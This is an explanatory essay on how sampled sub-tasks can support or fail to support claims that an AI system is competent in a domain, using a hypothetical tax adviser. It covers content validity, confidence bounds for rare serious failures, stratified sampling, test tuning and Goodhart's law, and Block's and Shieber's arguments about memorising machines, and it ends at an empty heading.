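# Testing AI systems' claimed competence by sampling sub-tasks

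## The method and the conditions it depends on

Sampling sub-tasks is a way to check a claim that an AI system is good at a whole field of work. Nobody can test the system on every task in the field, so a tester gives it some of them, grades the answers and infers from the grades how it would do on the rest. Driving tests, school exams and professional licensing exams rely on the same inference. Developers also rely on it when they compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed, published sets of questions, each with a scoring rule.

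Suppose a company sells an AI system as a competent tax adviser. This is a claim of competence, a statement that a system can do the tasks of a field, or of most fields, at a stated standard. The claim covers a domain, the full set of tasks the system is said to do, with each task weighted by how often it comes up or how much it matters. The tax adviser's domain ranges from telling a plumber whether she can deduct her van to preparing a full year's return and answering a letter from the tax authority. The van question comes up every day. Few clients emigrate with shares in three countries, but a mistake in such a case costs far more.

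A sub-task is one question or piece of work within the domain that someone can set and grade by itself, and the sub-tasks the tester sets make up the sample. Say the tester sets 200, and the grader (a person, a program or another AI model that decides whether an answer is good) accepts 188 of the answers, a score of 94%. A buyer then concludes that the system would do about 94% of the remaining work acceptably, that it is therefore a competent tax adviser, and that it can take over the firm's smaller clients.

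### From a score to a conclusion

The buyer has made several inferences there, and each needs different support. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out a standard way of separating them, from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. Scoring turns what the system did into a number. Generalisation uses that number to infer performance on similar tasks. Extrapolation infers performance in the real domain from performance on similar tasks, and the last step uses that to make a decision. The buyer may learn a good deal from 200 questions about how the system would do on another 200 by the same author, but much less about how it would handle a client who arrives with a shoebox of receipts.

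Generalisation is the step that statisticians understand best. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat it as using the average error on the test questions to estimate the expected error over the population that the questions came from. They give three conditions that are together sufficient: the test questions are independent of the system, which rules out training on them; they are independent random draws from one population; and there are enough of them for the precision required. By the law of large numbers, the average error is then likely to be close to the expected error.

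A little algebra shows where the weighting comes in. Give each task t a weight w(t), with the weights adding up to 1, and let p(t) be the chance that the system does the task acceptably. Performance on the domain is then

P = Σ w(t) p(t).

If the tester draws questions with probabilities w(t), the expected score equals P. If the tester uses other probabilities q(t), the expected score is Σ q(t) p(t), and adding more questions reduces random error but doesn't correct any difference from P. Suppose the tax system handles 98% of routine questions and 40% of hard ones, and 90% of clients ask routine questions. Its average over clients is 92.2%, but a sample of only routine questions would give about 98%. If half the money at stake were in the hard questions, a buyer who weighted questions by money would get 69%.

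Extrapolation has no such theorem behind it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains the difficulty with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Every emerald examined so far is green, but each also fits the invented predicate "grue", which applies to emeralds that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The observations cannot determine which predicate to apply to emeralds not yet examined. In the same way, the 188 accepted answers fit the descriptions "competent tax adviser" and "good at questions that quote the relevant rule" equally well. These descriptions imply different results only when a client brings a problem without the rule, so another thousand questions that quote it would not show which description is right.

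Accurate results on two sub-tasks can also miss a failure in the whole task, as Reynolds shows with a hypothetical example from legal research. A model answers 90% of questions correctly when the question supplies the legal text. Lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a search-based product. But suppose the product's search misses the controlling case on a fifth of requests, and the lawyers don't run their own search. Then a fifth of the finished memos are defective, even though both percentages are accurate.

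Reynolds's remedy is to write down five things about each result: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. For the tax adviser, any of these could differ between the test and actual use. The tester may have examined the model alone while the company sells it with a search tool and a human reviewer, and last year's score was measured under last year's tax law.

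### Three claims that need different tests

"Competent" can mean that the system does acceptable work on a large share of the domain. A random sample of sub-tasks, drawn according to the weighting, tests that claim directly.

A buyer may instead take the claim to mean that the system almost never fails seriously. A serious failure is an answer so bad that a competent person would almost never give it, such as advising a client to leave a foreign bank account off the return. An average score doesn't show how serious the errors are. Two systems could each get 12 of the 200 questions wrong and score 94%, even if one overlooks a small allowance twelve times while the other overlooks it ten times and twice advises a client to commit a crime. To test for serious failures, the grader has to record how bad each wrong answer is. Rare failures seldom turn up in small samples, so the tester also has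 to set far more questions or search for such failures deliberately.

Testing a claim of competence in every field requires a separate sample and a separate score for each field. If inheritance tax makes up 2% of the adviser's work, the system can get every inheritance question wrong and still score 98% overall. Reynolds warns that people who rely on a report that gives only the mean may lose distinctions that matter for their own use. When a developer claims competence in general, nobody has a complete list of fields to sample from.

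### The four conditions

Any inference from the sampled sub-tasks to the whole domain depends on four conditions: the sample represents the domain, the sub-tasks are separable, the grader can tell good answers from bad, and nobody tuned the system to the test.

Test designers discuss representation as content validity, the degree to which a test's questions cover all the important parts of the domain. Somebody first has to define the domain, a step that Sireci and Faulkner-Bond describe as turning an abstract attribute into concrete content, typically with lists of topics and the kinds of thinking they call for. American hiring rules have relied on the same idea. Under the 1978 text of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in the Code of Federal Regulations, an employer could defend a hiring test to the extent that it was "a representative sample of the content of the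 job". *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) raises the concern that an evaluation of an AI system may cover only the part of an ability that is easy to measure. For example, a program can mark a tax question with one numerical answer more easily than advice on whether to incorporate a business, so a test author in a hurry will leave out the advice.

Sub-tasks are separable when success on each, tested alone, predicts success on the work they make up. Content validity depends on a similar assumption, that a test author can break the ability into elements, as the chapter *Content validity* in an online measurement textbook points out. This assumption is doubtful for a year's tax return. A system may correctly answer separate questions on residence, depreciation and pension relief and still file a bad return, because it misjudged the client's residence at the start and every later figure followed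 from that. Or the hard part may be noticing which questions to ask, which a list of ready-made questions doesn't test.

Bad grading makes the results unreliable even for the sampled cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka give an example from the ImageNet Challenge, a photograph-labelling contest that allowed five guesses and counted an answer as correct if any guess matched the official label. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan earn full marks, while two other breeds of schnauzer, a mailbox, a street sign and an Irish terrier count as an error, though all five are plausible for a dog sitting on a street. Tax memos are harder to grade because a fluent paragraph that cites a repealed provision looks right to any grader who does not know about the repeal.

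A system is tuned to a test when its developers aim its training, selection or set-up at that test's questions, format or scoring. They can do this without cheating, for example by building twenty versions and shipping the one that scores best on last year's tax paper. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training material, can give a system the same advantage without anyone intending it.

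All four conditions are based on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes two main threats to it, taken from the psychologist Samuel Messick. A test may leave out part of the ability, as a lopsided sample does, or its scores may depend on something other than the ability, as when a system has memorised the answers. The Code of Federal Regulations also let employers rely on construct validity by showing that a test measured some characteristic important for doing the job, even if it did not sample the job itself. A company that offers a high score on a reasoning test as evidence of competence at tax work is making the same kind of argument, and it should give the buyer evidence that scores on the test are correlated with performance on tax work.

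### The school inspector

In *The flawed Turing test* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, illustrated tuning with a story about a school inspector who has to judge the all-round education of a group of 14-year-olds. The children contrast the Montagnards with the Girondins when asked about the French Revolution, answer questions about prime numbers quickly, and can all play passable pieces from *The Magic Flute*. The inspector then learns that the principal had predicted the questions, which hardly vary between inspections, and that the school has taught nothing but eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart's operas for three years. The inspector can still credit the children with some ability, but no longer has any idea how well educated they are.

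Armstrong attributed the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. The post also quotes a related observation by the social scientist Donald Campbell, that relying on a social statistic invites people to corrupt it. In the school example, while nobody prepares for the inspector, children who know about the Girondins have usually had a broad education, so their answer is good evidence of one. Once the principal aims at the inspection, the school can produce the same answer with less effort. This works only because the questions are predictable, since a principal who could not foresee them would have had to teach everything.

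The post was really about the Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine and a person by text and tries to tell which is which. Armstrong asked readers to imagine that nobody had heard of the test and that someone built an AI to track rats across a city. If that AI then passed a Turing test, an observer could conclude that it was very probably intelligent, because its maker had not aimed at conversation and general ability would be the natural explanation. But nearly everyone has heard of the test, and Armstrong was willing to bet that the first machines to pass would be built specifically to pass it. Rapaport (2026) reports in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people think large language models have passed and so show signs of thinking, some think they have passed without being intelligent, and some think they have not passed.

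For the tax adviser, 94% can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how the system achieved it. It is better evidence when it comes from a general model that nobody prepared for tax than from one that its maker trained on a decade of past papers. But language models train on so much public text that a buyer can seldom be sure which kind of model they are being offered, so they have to look for direct evidence of tuning.

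Armstrong acknowledged that this was a matter of degree, and that a longer and more complex test would deserve more confidence. He advised varying the tests, keeping them secret and changing the rules without warning. In the comments, he suggested asking a chatbot to do calculus and a calculus program to make music. Readers objected that the judge in a Turing test can already ask anything, so there is no fixed set of questions to prepare a system for.

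### No domains of stupidity

Armstrong answered in a follow-up post the same month, *General intelligence test* (2013). He suggested that the space of possible conversations may be smaller than it looks, and that a machine with the internet's store of dialogue and some reasonably clever algorithms might cover it and be able to do little else. The tester should therefore test the system on things outside whatever it was good at. People usually define general intelligence as performing well in most environments, but Armstrong proposed defining it as not performing stupidly in a novel environment.

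The proposal is an argument about sampling. No tester can try every environment, but if the tester might pick any of them, only a system with general ability could be expected to cope. Passing one test is therefore evidence of general ability largely because the tester could have chosen any of the others. Descartes had a similar idea in the seventeenth century. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Test* quotes, he granted that machines might do some things as well as people or better, but held that they would inevitably fail at others, because reason is a universal instrument and a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action.

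Readers pressed Armstrong on the word "stupidly", which he had not defined. People do badly at unfamiliar tasks, even ordinary ones such as finding a typo in a web page's code, and most mathematicians cannot compose music. Armstrong agreed that humans are stupid in many domains and that general intelligence comes in degrees. In the comments on *The flawed Turing test* he settled on a softer standard: the machine should not be extremely stupid in any area where humans have minimal competence. This version is much easier to use. It combines two of the claims about the tax adviser, that serious failures are very rare and that this holds in every field, and extends them to the whole of human life.

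It remains unclear what a failure would prove. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that odd errors do not by themselves show that an AI system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that excelling at one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad ability. If so, an absurd answer about inheritance tax counts against the company's claim that its adviser almost never fails seriously, but does not settle how intelligent the system is. Armstrong similarly conceded that his own tests were unfair to the machine, and that he could not think of a way to catch the impostors without also failing systems that deserved to pass.

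## Sampling theory: how many questions support a claim

A tax system that gives 188 acceptable answers to 200 questions scores 94%, but its average over the whole domain may be a few points higher or lower. It may also make serious mistakes that none of the 200 questions revealed. If the tester drew the questions at random, probability theory limits how far the average is likely to be from 94% and how common serious mistakes are likely to be. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) used probability theory to define what it means for a person or a machine to understand a subject, and to calculate how many questions a tester needs to ask.

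### Understanding as two conditions

Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe a domain by a set of questions, a probability that weights each question, a set of possible answers, and a scoring rule that gives every answer a number from 0 to 1. They call an answer that scores 0 "ridiculous", meaning a serious failure. "I don't know" is always a possible answer, and its score depends on the question. It should score close to 0 as a reply to 1 + 1, but it may be the best answer a tax adviser can give about a point that no court has settled.

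A system understands the domain if it meets two conditions:

average score over the domain ≥ PG, and

probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ RID.

PG is the passing grade, for example 0.7, and RID is a much smaller number, for example 0.001. A system that answers 99% of questions perfectly and the other 1% absurdly averages 0.99 but still fails, because its rate of absurd answers exceeds RID. RID can't be zero, because no finite number of questions could distinguish a system that never gives a ridiculous answer from one that gives one in a trillion. People also credit each other with understanding despite occasional lapses.

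Leyton-Brown and Shoham mean this as a definition of understanding as well as a test for it. They follow the pragmatist philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a concept has no meaning beyond its practical effects. On this view, looking inside the system for deeper understanding would add nothing. Other researchers would rather inspect the internals, because people can manipulate tests. A buyer of tax advice can use the two conditions without taking a side, since she wants to know whether the advice is usually good and almost never terrible.

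### Pass, fail or no verdict

The tester draws n questions independently, scores the answers, and records the average score and the fraction of ridiculous answers. The true values will differ somewhat from these, so the tester works out a range for each. The calculation uses a standard measure of the distance between an observed value x and a possible true value y:

d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

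The range contains every y for which d(x, y) is at most ln(1/δ)/n, where δ is the risk of error that the tester accepts. Asking more questions narrows the range.

The system passes if the bottom of the range for its average is at least PG and the top of the range for ridiculous answers is at most RID. It fails if the whole range for the average lies below PG, or the whole range for ridiculous answers lies above RID. Otherwise the tester draws no conclusion and needs more questions. Since either result can fail a system, the tester has two chances to fail it wrongly, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham use δ/2 instead of δ for that verdict. A pass needs no correction because both of its conditions must hold.

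They prove that a verdict reached this way is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming only that the tester draws the questions independently from the domain's distribution. The result holds for a domain of any size and for any kind of system, even a giant table of stored answers. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has calculated the limits of such a machine.

δ limits the probability that an incompetent system passes the test, not the probability that a system that passed is incompetent. With δ = 0.05, up to five of every hundred incompetent systems would pass on average, and if only incompetent systems took the test, every pass would be a mistake.

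For the tax system, 94% on 200 questions gives a lower limit of 0.89 and an upper limit of about 0.975. A buyer with a passing grade of 0.85 can accept it. A buyer who insists on 0.9 gets no verdict, and would need about 300 questions with the same score. Leyton-Brown and Shoham give these figures for other test lengths, with δ = 0.05:

| Questions asked | Lower limit on the true average after a score of 0.9 | Upper limit on ridiculous answers after seeing none | Upper limit after seeing three |
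|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.811 | 2.95% | 9.13% |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.30% | 0.94% |
| 10,000 | 0.892 | 0.030% | 0.094% |
| 100,000 | 0.898 | 0.0030% | 0.0094% |

A thousand questions are enough for most purposes if the buyer cares only about the average. To check for ridiculous answers, Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 as a rule of thumb. They estimate that having a person judge one answer costs $5 to $50. At $10 per answer, the 10,000-question test costs $100,000, and the developer must pay again whenever it retrains the model or the questions change.

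### The rule of three

The column for systems that gave no ridiculous answers follows a rule from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed the rule to surgeons who reported operations with no complications. If none of n patients had the complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. A surgeon who has never cut a bile duct in 100 operations can rule out a rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

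If the true failure rate is r, the chance of n answers in a row without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate is the one at which this chance falls to 5%, so n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) ≈ −r, so r ≈ 3/n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests of whether AI models produce harmful answers. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 safe answers with no failures. AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts, is large enough for that, and a model that answers all of them safely has a rate below about 0.57%. The set is much less useful for rarer failures. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would answer all 520 prompts safely 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05% would do so 77% of the time, so a clean result hardly distinguishes them.

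The right limit depends on how many answers people will rely on. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest choosing a number of future answers and setting the limit so that, with 95% probability, none of them is ridiculous. For 100 answers, (1 − RID)¹⁰⁰ = 0.95, which makes RID 0.00051 (they print 0.00052). To certify a rate that low, the tester needs about 5,840 answers without a single ridiculous one. The test must always be about 58 times as long as the run of answers it certifies, so a system that will answer a million questions would need a test of about 58 million.

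Good systems often fall short of this standard too. A system that gives a ridiculous answer once in 10,000 questions, five times less often than the limit allows, has only a 56% chance of getting through 5,840 questions without one. If it gives one ridiculous answer, the tester can neither pass nor fail it and has to keep asking.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against relying on the upper limit alone. Someone who has seen no failures usually knows other things about the system, and the article recommends stating that knowledge as a prior probability and using all of it in the decision. A deliberately cautious upper limit can mislead when used in a further calculation. This is good advice for a tester who has real evidence about similar systems, but much of the support for the claim must then come from the prior.

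### Very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft long before language models. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even that rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

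Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer can infer from a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. The probability that the program then runs for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, an observer must first see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

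The same formula works for questions. To be 95% sure that the next 100 answers will all be correct, an observer with no prior opinion needs to see 1,900 correct answers and no errors, about a third of the 5,840 that Leyton-Brown and Shoham's method requires. Their method is stricter because it requires 95% confidence that the failure rate is low enough to give a 95% chance of 100 correct answers in a row. Littlewood and Strigini note that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs.

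Such beliefs would need evidence of their own. In one of their examples, an engineer needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The test adds so little evidence that the engineer has to believe in the million hours almost from the start. A developer's good record doesn't help much either. If a method of building software has succeeded n times out of n, with no prior knowledge about the method, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten give a 92% chance.

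In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in the same year by calculating how long a test would take. If a flight control program had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, one copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would still need 114 years.

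Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for programs that rarely receive inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a program handles one input a month and a tester can run one every tenth of a second, the test takes 16 days. A language model resembles this case more than it resembles a flight controller, because a tester can run thousands of copies at once without waiting for clients. But Butler and Finelli also warned that someone has to determine whether each output is right, which often takes longer than running the program. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion graded answers, which would cost $30 billion at $10 each.

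Some industries avoid relying on such claims. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidance that forbids assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure. A plant that needs better protection gets it from separate safety mechanisms.

Unlike a flight controller, a language model produces answers with probabilities, so a tester can estimate how likely a bad answer is even for a question the model happened to answer well. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this probability for each question in a test set, fitted a line to the ten highest values after a logarithmic transformation, and extended the line to predict the highest value in a much larger set. When they forecast misuse risks for 90,000 questions from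 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports similar success in predicting the risk on 70% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests from the other 30%.

These forecasts go beyond what counting failures could support, but they depend on the worst cases in the large set continuing the pattern of the worst cases in the small one. A factor of ten is also a wide margin for someone deciding whether to release a product.

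### Are the draws independent?

Few testers meet the theorem's single assumption, that questions are sampled at random. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions and 7.0% used it for all of them, while 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain. Only 16% used an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test to compare results. For the rest, a reader can still calculate a lower limit from the score and the number of questions, but the theorem applies only if the questions were sampled at random.

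Randomly sampled questions may still come in groups. A tax exam might describe 20 clients and ask ten questions about each, and a system that misreads one client's circumstances will get several of those ten wrong. The exam then has fewer than 200 independent pieces of evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals (2024)* compared the usual standard error, which measures how far a score is likely to be from the true average, with one that accounts for groups. On two popular benchmarks, the one that accounts for groups could be more than three times as large. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, a factor of three means that 900 grouped questions give as much information as 100 independent ones.

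The tester also has to choose which average to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Any claim of competence concerns the population. NIST's *New Report* explains that estimates of population accuracy need wider intervals because they have to allow for the choice of questions, and that two models may differ clearly on a benchmark without differing clearly on the population.

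Leyton-Brown and Shoham's calculation also assumes the scores are correct. If the grader notices only half of all ridiculous answers, 5,840 answers with no recorded failure put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the true failure rate, instead of 0.05%. A grader that wrongly marks one good answer in 1,000 as ridiculous would record about six failures for a perfect system in the same sample. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a way to correct for AI graders' errors. The tester collects correct labels for a small set of answers to estimate how often the AI grader errs, has it grade a much larger set, and compares the resulting failure rate with a threshold adjusted for those errors.

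### One bad field in fifty

A high average can hide complete failure in one small field, as in the inheritance tax example, and random questions may not reveal it. Suppose a domain has 50 equally weighted fields, and a system answers everything correctly in 49 of them and nothing in the last. Its average is 98%. If the tester draws 100 questions at random from the whole domain, each has a 2% chance of coming from the failed field, and the chance that none do is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Otherwise, the tester will typically see two or so wrong answers and may not notice that they come from the same field.

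Asking one question from each field is certain to reveal the failure, with half as many questions. This is stratified sampling, in which the tester divides the domain into parts and draws questions at random from each. Stratified sampling doesn't bias the average as long as the tester weights each field's score by that field's share of the domain. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers use random or stratified sampling.

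The advantage of sampling every field is smaller when the weakness is partial. If the system gets half of the questions in the bad field right, a test with one question per field misses the problem 50% of the time. A test with two per field misses it 25% of the time, compared with 37% for 100 questions drawn at random from the whole domain. Examiners who test doctors call a related problem case specificity, meaning that a doctor who handles one case well may handle the next one badly. Finding partial weaknesses takes many questions in every field.

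Certifying that ridiculous answers are rare in all 50 fields takes many more questions. At 5,840 clean answers per field, the tester needs 292,000, which would cost $2.9 million to grade at $10 each. The tester doesn't have to lower δ to allow for 50 separate tests, because the system must pass in every field, and a system that is unsafe in any field has at most a 5% chance of passing in that field. Stratification also depends on a complete list of fields. If the developer's list leaves out inheritance tax, no number of questions from the listed fields will test it.

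A tester who suspects a particular weakness can search for it instead of sampling at random. Kaur describes a hypothetical search that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed search is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to random prompts would be in deciding whether the failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. But a search that succeeds against 90% of both safe and unsafe systems gives no evidence, so the tester has to know how the search performs on systems known to be safe. Even then, the search doesn't show how often ordinary clients would meet the failure.

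### Explanations in place of questions

A pupil who correctly explains long multiplication gives the teacher evidence of how they would multiply any pair of numbers, including pairs the teacher never asked about. Leyton-Brown and Shoham use this kind of evidence in their test. When the system explains an answer with a definite procedure, the tester works out which other questions the procedure covers, what share of the domain they make up and what score the procedure would earn on them. The tester credits the system with that score and samples only the questions that no procedure covers.

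In their example, half of a domain is multiplication and half is literature. Once the system has given a correct procedure for multiplying, the tester asks only about literature. Only that half is still uncertain, so the range for the overall average is half as wide. Getting a range that narrow without the procedure would take about four times as many questions. To support the same claim about how rarely the system gives ridiculous answers, the tester would need about 2,920 clean answers on literature instead of 5,840 from the whole domain.

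The saving rests on two assumptions, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham state: the system really used the procedure it described, and it would reliably use the same procedure on every other question the procedure covers. They therefore accept only unambiguous procedures, such as a piece of code, an equation or a lookup in a named table. As a warning, they print a conversation from November 2023 in which ChatGPT was asked whether event B or event C began first. B took place during event A, while C began after A began and ended before B ended. This isn't enough information to tell which began first, but ChatGPT gave wrong answers with plausible explanations that didn't support them.

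A tester can't check the second assumption with a small sample. Suppose she asks 300 multiplication questions and the system gets them all right. By the rule of three, it may still fail on 1% of multiplications, or 0.5% of the whole domain, which is about ten times the permitted rate of ridiculous answers. Showing that the system meets the permitted rate would take thousands of multiplication questions, which the explanation was supposed to make unnecessary.

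The assumption is much safer when the system writes a program and the product runs that program on every relevant question. The tester can then read the code or prove things about it. A tax product could earn credit this way if it calculates depreciation with a fixed program. If it instead states the depreciation rules and then produces each figure afresh, the tester would need other evidence that it follows them.

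### A different mix of tasks

All of these results hold for the distribution from which the tester drew the questions. If clients ask a different mix, a low failure rate on the test may become a high one in use. Let w(t) be the weight of task t in the test, u(t) its weight in use, and f(t) the chance of a serious failure on it. Then

Σ u(t) f(t) ≤ M × Σ w(t) f(t), where M is the largest value of u(t)/w(t).

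If no task is more than M times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most M times the rate in the test. When M is 2, for example, the failure rate can at most double. But M can be very large, and if clients bring any task that had no chance of appearing in the test, this bound does not limit the failure rate.

Suppose the tax system has passed with 5,840 clean answers, so its rate of serious failure is probably below 0.05%. Those failures could all be in one type of case, such as emigrants with foreign shares, that made up 0.01% of the cases the test sampled from. A system that gave disastrous advice in every such case would still have a 56% chance of passing. If a firm that specialises in emigrants used this system and drew half its clients from this group, all of those clients would get disastrous advice.

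A test author may not notice the difference between the two mixes. Leyton-Brown and Shoham mention questions so obvious that nobody thinks to include them, although they suspect that a system without basic knowledge would also fail harder questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics exams that forbid calculators. These exams use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so good results on them don't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

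Jones and colleagues' forecasts also assume that inputs in testing and in use come from the same distribution. Littlewood and Strigini found the same limit in ordinary software, where an operating system's reliability differed greatly from one site to another. To apply one site's result to another, an engineer would have needed to measure how demanding each site was, and in 1993 nobody knew how.

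## Theory when the system may have been built to pass

If a tester draws questions at random, luck is unlikely to mislead her, but a developer who prepares for the test still might. In the extreme case, the developer builds a machine that stores an acceptable answer to everything a tester could ask. Philosophers have used this machine to argue against the Turing test, and computer scientists have calculated how large it would have to be.

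### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a list of every string of sentences that people could type one after another in an hour. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words. A large team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which at least one party always replies sensibly, and records them on tape. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one and types its second sentence, B. The judge then types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, and so on.

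The machine can keep up a sensible conversation for an hour, whatever the judge types. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the tape. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same objection in 1956, but Block worked it out in detail.

Block was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The machine has that capacity but no intelligence, so Block concluded that intelligence also depends on how a system produces its answers. Some philosophers reject this conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

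One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block took an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because a definition of intelligence should hold in every conceivable case. That reply is fair for a definition, but someone buying a tax adviser needs to rule out only machines that a developer could build.

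### The test as an interactive proof

Shieber accepted that Block's machine is logically possible but argued that it is physically impossible, first in a short paper, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), and then in a longer one, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). Good replies in a random sample of conversations show that a system could handle most conversations, including those that nobody tried, and no physical store could hold replies to that many.

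The first step borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. In such a proof, a prover convinces a verifier of something by answering questions that the verifier chooses partly at random. Suppose the prover says that two large networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks which one it was. If the networks differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same network with different labels, the prover can only guess, with a one in two chance of being right each time and about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

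Shieber treated a conversation test in a similar way. Suppose a system has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. The tester draws k conversations at random and passes the system if it replies sensibly in more than three quarters of them. Write L for the first threshold and S for the second. The probability that a system without the general capacity passes is then less than

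e^(−ck), where c = (S − L)² / (2(1 − L)).

With L = 1/2 and S = 3/4, c is 1/16. The limit on the probability of a false pass is then about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000, as Shieber says. For 300, both papers give 1 in 10¹⁰, but the formula gives e^(−18.75), or about 7 in 10⁹. A limit of 1 in 10¹⁰ requires about 370 conversations.

The slip doesn't affect the argument. Shieber remarks that if everyone on Earth took the 300-conversation test, one would expect no false passes. This is true even though the formula would allow about 50, because the formula is a loose upper limit. The distance measure d from the previous section gives a tighter limit of e^(−300 × d(0.75, 0.5)), which is less than 1 in 10¹⁷.

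A tax adviser that handles just over half of its cases would be useless, so a tester can choose stricter thresholds, though these require a longer test. If the tester instead sets L at 80% and S at 90%, c falls to 1/40, and the chance of a false pass after 300 conversations is at most about 1 in 1,800.

### How much a machine would have to memorise

In the second step of his argument, Shieber estimates how many conversations a memorising machine would have to store. English text carries only about one bit of information per character, because earlier words make later ones partly predictable. There are therefore about 2ⁿ typical conversations of n characters, and each extra character doubles that number.

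To get an upper limit on storage, Shieber supposed that a machine could keep one bit in every region of space as small as physics allows, about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, throughout the accessible universe. That gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. There are about 2⁶⁷⁰, or 5 × 10²⁰¹, conversations of 670 characters (about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech), so 10²⁰⁰ bits could hold even a one-bit reply to only 2% of them. Each further second of speech divides the share the machine can cover by about 100,000.

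The result hardly depends on the physical assumptions. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the necessary conversation would grow to about 800 words, still under five minutes. Shieber's calculations for a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also account for the time a signal takes to travel from the store to the judge. Replies stored too far away would arrive too late, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius that held a terabit in every cubic centimetre could sustain a conversation for 5.6 seconds.

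Both steps of the argument are necessary. A machine that must answer only the questions in one test needs very little storage, because storage grows in proportion to the test's length. The storage needed becomes impossibly large only if the machine must be able to answer most of the questions the tester could have asked, and its performance on the random sample is the evidence that it can.

Block had anticipated an amended definition that required a system to avoid this kind of explosion in size. He objected that such a definition no longer judged intelligence by behaviour alone, because it added a condition about what happens inside the system. Shieber answered that, given a very weak assumption about physics, behaviour in a long enough test can show that the condition holds. He claimed that Block's argument against the Turing test fails, but did not claim to have proved that passing the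 test is sufficient for intelligence.

### What a tester has to get right

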